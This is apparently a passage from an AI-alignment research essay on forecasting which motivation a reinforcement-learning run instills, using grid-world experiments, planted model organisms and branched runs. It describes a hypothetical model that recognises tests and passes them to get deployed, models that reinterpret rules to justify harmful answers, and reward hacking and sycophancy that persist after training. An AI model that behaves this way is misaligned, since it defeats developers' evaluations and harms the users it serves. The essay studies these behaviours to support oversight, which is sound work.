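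Substantially longer training made the mouse only slightly more robust in the dish task. A longer run should make up for a smaller share of separating levels if only their number matters, but later levels may have less effect because a mouse that becomes more settled in the wrong goal will try the right one less often.

### Training on the worst levels

A corner-seeking mouse that fails on one level in a thousand has an average regret of at most 0.001, but its regret on that level can be close to 1. Minimax-regret training tries to minimize the worst regret on any level instead of the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best achievable worst case is also within ε of optimal on every mix of those levels. This guarantee doesn't depend on the share α, so it applies however rare the levels are where the wrong goal fails. It does require access to those levels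 during training and a reward that is correct on them.

In practice, a second program searches for levels with high regret and trains the mouse on those. The simpler method stores these levels and replays them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels to find similar ones. At a share of 1 percent in the corner task, all of these methods taught the mouse to seek the cheese. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible reward on each level exactly, it taught the intended goal in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 percent.

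Without that calculation, the program estimates regret by comparing the mouse's current reward on a level with the highest it has achieved there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task. High rewards were hard to get by chance on the separating levels, so the program underestimated how much reward the mouse was losing. REINFORCE has much the same problem, because a mouse that never finds the cheese gets no signal that it should have gone there.

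These results show that basin volume under the starting distribution can't by itself determine which goal the network learns, because the new training method changes the learned goal without changing the network or that distribution. They don't distinguish the effect of the loss gap from the effect of effective updates, because choosing more of the levels that separate the two goals increases both, as does raising α.

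### Separating the gap from the count

The average gap is the share of episodes that separate the goals multiplied by the reward at stake in each. An experimenter could therefore hold the gap fixed and vary the number of separating episodes. For example, 1 percent of episodes could separate the goals with a full point at stake in one set of runs, and 10 percent with a tenth of a point at stake in another. A second comparison would hold the number of separating episodes fixed and vary the gap, by giving a run with a 1 percent share ten times as many updates as a run with a 10 percent share.

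The dish task suggests a third comparison. The mouse sees the grid as a stack of layers, one for each kind of object, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish in six layers to encourage dish-seeking. Changing the number of copies makes the dish easier or harder to represent without changing any reward.

| Comparison | Loss gap with a fixed tolerance | Free energy with regret | Number of separating episodes |
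|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of episodes with 0.1 at stake, instead of 1% with 1 at stake | same goal | same goal | cheese more likely |
| 1% share in a run ten times as long, instead of 10% | cheese less likely | nearly the same | same goal |
| Dish in six layers instead of one | same goal | dish more likely | same goal |

Weighting each episode by the reward at stake would make the average push equal in the first comparison, but the runs with more separating episodes should still depend less on luck. The algorithm must also preserve the difference in stakes, which rules out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In the third comparison, the extra layers probably also speed up learning about the dish, so the runs would have to be long enough that this head start doesn't decide the result.

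Varying the starting policy would help separate the effect of volume from the effect of the training path. Half the runs could start with a mouse that already seeks the cheese and half with one that seeks the corner, and all would train on the same mix with a small α. If free energy determines the outcome, both halves should end with the same goal, even if that means some cheese-seekers turn into corner-seekers. If the mouse can learn only from successes it happens to sample, the cheese-seekers and many of the corner-seekers should keep their original goals.

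## How slack could be estimated for a real training run

In the grid games, the experimenters knew both goals and set the reward gap. A laboratory training a language model doesn't have that knowledge or control, but it can copy its model, give the copies different motivations, and measure how the planned training affects each copy. Suppose it plans a reinforcement-learning run of 5,000 updates from an existing checkpoint, with 1,024 responses per update. The candidate motivations are A and B from the running example, with average rewards of 0.601 and 0.600. The laboratory wants to forecast which one the run will favour.

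### Building the candidates

The easiest way to make a copy is to prompt the checkpoint with a description of the motivation. Prompted copies share the same weights, so neither has gained or lost skills through extra training, and they are good enough for comparing rewards. For the later steps, the motivation has to be in the weights, because further training might teach a prompted model to ignore its prompt.

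*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable pair of models, which assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The first copy trained on documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and the second on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. This stage, called midtraining, comes between pretraining and chat training. The main experiment used a model with about 110 billion parameters and 190 million tokens of midtraining. Both copies then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit pick the same crew. On test cases where the two differ, the first copy followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose profit 92 percent of the time.

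The copies should also be equally capable. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that training a model on another model's answers can lower its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Mixing in the trained model's own answers to unrelated questions from the start prevented most of this loss and kept the planted trait. Adding them only afterwards restored the score but weakened the trait.

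Benchmarks are far too coarse to confirm a match, however. The standard version of GPQA has 198 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, 36 times the gap of 0.001. Sampling more responses doesn't remove accidental differences between copies. If copies with the same motivation vary in average reward with a standard deviation of 0.005, detecting the gap at two standard errors takes about 200 copies with each motivation. The laboratory could use fewer copies by also comparing them on tasks where both motivations call for the same behaviour. Any difference there reflects skill, and the laboratory can subtract it, provided skill matters about equally on the other tasks.

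Planting can also have unintended side effects. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes a model that was trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 and then brought up PRISM-4 when the prompt was only "Imagine a world". If a grader penalizes such lapses, part of the measured gap comes from the planting.

### Measuring the reward gap

The average reward of each copy over N responses has a standard error of 0.5/√N, so the difference between two copies has a standard error of 0.5√(2/N). To detect a gap of 0.001 at two standard errors,

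2 × 0.5 × √(2/N) = 0.001

which gives N = 2 million responses per candidate, or 4 million in all. The planned run would itself generate only 5.12 million. Even then, sampling error would push the measured gap below two standard errors half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 84 percent takes 4.5 million responses per candidate.

Giving both copies the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel. If the copies' rewards on the same task have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.5² × (1 − ρ), and the number of tasks needed falls to 2 million × (1 − ρ). If difficulty accounts for 80 percent of the variance, ρ is 0.8 and 400,000 tasks are enough.

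In the gold-cupcake case, where the copies behave identically on all but one task in a thousand, the formula gives a sample size of 4,000 tasks. Only about four of these would separate the copies, too few to trust the formula. A laboratory that can recognise the separating tasks should instead measure the difference in reward between the copies on those tasks and multiply it by the tasks' share of the total. Finding 25 of them among 25,000 tasks would give the share to within about 20 percent.

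The gap can be estimated less precisely for a short run, because a small gap can't reliably affect training over a limited number of responses. By the gate model's formula, an evenly spread gap much below 0.003 wouldn't reliably affect a run of 122,880 responses, like the earlier one on mathematics problems, so for a run of that length it would be enough to show that the gap is that small.

The laboratory should measure the gap between the motivations even when they appear tied. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on tasks where the charter and profit agree, using a 26-billion-parameter model. After supervised fine-tuning on these tasks, the copy trained on charter documents followed the charter 34 points more often than a control trained without them. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose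 profit.

One possible reason is that the charter is harder to apply. The model has to order the voyages, check each crew's qualifications and work through several tie-breakers, whereas profit mainly requires comparing prices. A model that can't reason in writing may make more mistakes with the charter and so get less reward, even though the two motivations would get equal reward if applied perfectly. Comparing the rewards of the two copies would test this.

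### Measuring the push on the motivation

A reward gap doesn't tell us how fast the model will move. For that, let z be the log-odds that the model takes A's action instead of B's in a set of test situations where they differ. Under plain SGD, the effect of a response on z depends on how well its gradient lines up with the gradient of z. Adam divides each component of the gradient by roughly √v, where v is a running average of that component's square. A response with gradient g therefore moves z by about

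η Σ gₖzₖ / √vₖ

where zₖ is the derivative of z with respect to parameter k. The average of this quantity over many responses gives the drift per update, and its variance divided by the batch size gives the variance of the noise.

The laboratory doesn't need to store millions of gradients. For the simplest policy-gradient update, it can shift all the weights slightly in the direction zₖ/√vₖ, measure how much the response's log-probability changes, and multiply that change by the response's reward minus the baseline. This takes one or two extra passes through the model per response, and the laboratory can reuse the responses from the reward comparison if they come from the current checkpoint.

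The estimate assumes that v stays fixed, and it leaves out gradient clipping and any penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles the optimizer more directly, by replaying recorded prompts, responses and rewards through the Adam update and adding up the expected change in a trait. But it computes every gradient at the starting model, so it doesn't account for how the gradients change as the model trains.

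In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) offer a way to check the estimate after each update. They give every sampled response a trait score s, such as 1 if it shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. They also divide the response's probability after the update by its probability before, to get a ratio ω. The change in the average trait score equals the covariance of ω and s, a result biologists call the Price equation. For example, suppose half of all responses show the trait, and an update makes each of these 1 percent more likely and each of the rest 1 percent less likely. The covariance is 0.005, so the trait rises from 50 to 50.5 percent of responses.

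This covers everything the update does, including side effects of tasks on which the candidates behave alike. However, it can only be done after the update, and Soubki and colleagues call it accounting rather than forecasting.

Their experiment also shows how much slack a run can leave. They trained a small language model for 100 updates on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right 75 percent of the time, two of three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint in the tests. A model that does this gets about 75 percent accuracy in training, while a model trained without hints reached 99 percent. The gap is more than five standard errors of a batch average, but training didn't close it in those two runs. The covariances, added up over each run, matched the measured changes to within 0.016 on average.

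### Branching the run

The most direct test is to start the planned training from each copy and compare the results. When Merrill and colleagues branched OLMo, they assumed that if losses matched at the end of the branches, they would keep matching. The equivalent assumption about motivations is riskier, because a disposition can look stable for a long time before the model happens to produce the alternative behavior.

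Each branch should inherit the state of the run as well as the weights. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) restored the learning-rate schedule and step count from a parent checkpoint, and branches with the same random keys gave the same result. Repeating one branch exactly takes little extra compute and can confirm that differences between the others come from the seeds.

If branches from both copies converge on A, the run leaves little slack for B. If each keeps its original motivation, the outcome depends on the starting point, at least over the length of the branch. The branches may also drift toward a different motivation, so the laboratory should include a branch from the original checkpoint for comparison.

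The experiment should track log-odds as well as percentages, because a fall from 99.9 to 99 percent is a larger move in log-odds than a fall from 90 to 50 percent. Planting the motivations only weakly also helps, so that one copy takes A's action 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. A reward gap has little effect on a copy that almost never tries the alternative.

Five seeds per copy, each trained for 500 updates, use as much training as the whole planned run. Even ten branches are too few to say much about rare outcomes. If all ten end with A, the true chance of ending with B could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence.

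### How long planted dispositions last

Several recent experiments have planted a disposition and then continued training. The disposition can disappear quickly when the new data directly oppose it. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of their 8,192 ambiguous examples, or 2 percent, with examples that favoured the other motivation. The charter-trained copy went from following the charter 90 percent of the time to 13 percent, and the profit-trained copy went from choosing profit 92 percent of the time to 46 percent. Both copies received the same number of opposing examples, but the charter-trained copy shifted more, by about 4.1 in log-odds against 2.6, which suggests that something besides the new examples favoured profit. Most of their results come from a single seed.

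This is hard to explain if the learner weighs all its evidence equally. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) calculates that such a Bayesian learner needs about as many contrary observations to reverse a disposition as it took to form it. After 10,000 observations, reversal would take about 10,000 contrary ones, although the first violation would typically come after only about 120. A document isn't equivalent to a training example, but the contrast between 164 examples and 190 million tokens suggests that late, direct evidence carries far more weight.

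*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports experiments in which opposing reinforcement learning took effect more slowly. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow a short constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 updates it gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, against 82 percent for a model without the constitution training. After 120 updates the two were about equal. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on other prompts held the rate to 65 percent. Tests at 60 updates would have greatly overstated how protective the planted character was.

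Training that doesn't oppose a disposition can erode it too. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to behave better in tests of murder and data theft, and fine-tuned both further on the model's own answers to generic questions. At the worst point, the version made by fine-tuning alone had lost 88 percent of the improvement, compared with 39 percent for the version that had also gone through midtraining. Each figure comes from one run.

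OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a larger test with a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training, including reinforcement learning, and finished with similar scores in science and coding. The copies still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but their average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents.

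How long a disposition lasts also depends on the disposition. Khursheed and colleagues planted two arbitrary preferences, one for certain cheeses and one for American companies. The cheese preference mostly survived later reinforcement learning, but the preference for American companies often eroded, even when the training didn't oppose the constitution. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) planted several kinds of misbehaviour and then used several methods to fine-tune the models on labels derived from their own answers. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80 percent of runs, but every method made sycophancy worse more often than better. A laboratory therefore can't rely on a persistence figure measured on another trait and has to run branches for the candidate motivations it is comparing.

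### From measurements to a forecast

Last, the laboratory measures robustness by adding random noise to each copy and recording how far z moves. The noise has the same absolute size for every copy and is distributed across the parameters as it is in real updates. This takes only a few hundred evaluations. A volume estimate could supplement it, though current estimators are too imprecise to compare two close candidates. Robustness matters most when the reward gap is zero. When there is a gap, the branches already include the effect of noise, so adding a bonus for the more robust motivation would count that effect twice.

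The results can then go into one forecast. All the figures in the table except the reward gap are invented. They assume that the model starts evenly balanced between A and B, that the gate's learning rate is 1, and that the push stays constant. Each ± is one standard error.

| Evidence added | Result | Forecast shift towards A in log-odds | Chance that A ends ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 0.001 ± 0.0005 | direction only | not yet known |
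| Push under Adam | 0.00025 ± 0.000125 per update | 1.25 ± 0.83 | 93% |
| Ten branches of 500 updates | average shift of 0.05 ± 0.055 | 0.83 ± 0.69 | 88% |
| Robustness to noise | B slightly sturdier | 0.83 ± 0.69 | 88% |
| Allowance for artificial copies and changing data | ± 1.0 | 0.83 ± 1.2 | 75% |

Over 5,000 updates, the measured push adds up to 1.25, with an error of 0.62. The run's own noise has a size of 0.55, which brings the combined error to 0.83. The branches suggest a weaker push, equivalent to 0.5 ± 0.55 over the whole run. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a total push of 0.83, with an error of 0.69 including the run's own noise.

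The laboratory would report a 75 percent chance that the run favours A. Its central forecast would be that the model takes A's action in about 70 percent of separating situations, with a range of roughly 40 to 90 percent.

The final allowance lowers the forecast more than any measurement does, and at present it would be a guess. The laboratory could replace that guess with an estimate by applying the whole procedure to small models, completing many full runs, and measuring how far off the forecasts are. The procedure takes nearly twice as much compute as the run it forecasts, so it makes sense to start with small models anyway.

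### What more compute would fix

With enough compute, a laboratory could make sampling error negligible, run hundreds of seeds and extend every branch to the full length of the run. That would remove much of the uncertainty in the table's middle rows, but the uncertainty in the last row is harder to reduce.

None of the measurements can reveal a candidate that nobody thought of. When the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply in 92 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the model without constitution training. One such argument was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". A laboratory that had compared only "avoids harm" with "ignores the rule" would have missed a third disposition, which keeps the rule but reads it narrowly. Training more branches from the original checkpoint would give more chances to notice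 unexpected dispositions, but it can't show that the list of candidates is complete.

Artificial copies may also differ from models that acquire the same motivation naturally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves biases in a model's activations that are visible even on the first few tokens of random text. In *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, Redwood Research notes that planted misbehaviour can be very easy to remove and proposes studying deeply ingrained behaviours instead. If natural motivations are more deeply ingrained, branches from planted copies will make training look more powerful than it is.

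One check is to plant each motivation in two ways, such as midtraining and fine-tuning, and compare the forecasts. The size of any disagreement gives a rough minimum for the allowance. With more compute, the laboratory could plant the motivation earlier and over a longer period, but the result would still be a copy that someone designed.

Compute helps more with the problem of changing data. In reinforcement learning, the mix of responses changes as the model does. The laboratory can use compute to repeat its measurements at later checkpoints or to run full-length branches, which include the change automatically. But it can't measure the effect of tasks that its developers haven't written yet.

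The procedure also forecasts a single run, whereas developers usually choose among several. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that developers test a model before release and change the training if they dislike the result. Suppose each run has a 75 percent chance of producing A, and developers keep training new models until one passes their tests. If A passes 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, the chance that the released model has motivation A rises to 96 percent. This selection adds 2.2 to the log-odds of A, more than twice the shift forecast for the entire run.

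Selection is much less useful if B can recognise the tests. If B passes 99 percent of the time because it wants to be deployed, the chance of A falls slightly, to 73 percent. Tests can also miss a difference that the model isn't hiding. In ordinary chat, the charter-trained models from Baines and colleagues endorsed the charter about equally often, whether or not the 2 percent of opposing examples had turned them towards profit.

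To include selection in the forecast, the laboratory can put its planted copies through the same tests and record how often each passes. More compute would make those pass rates more precise. It would also let developers try more runs against the same tests. If they adjust the training each time a model fails, they may end up teaching models to behave well only during tests.
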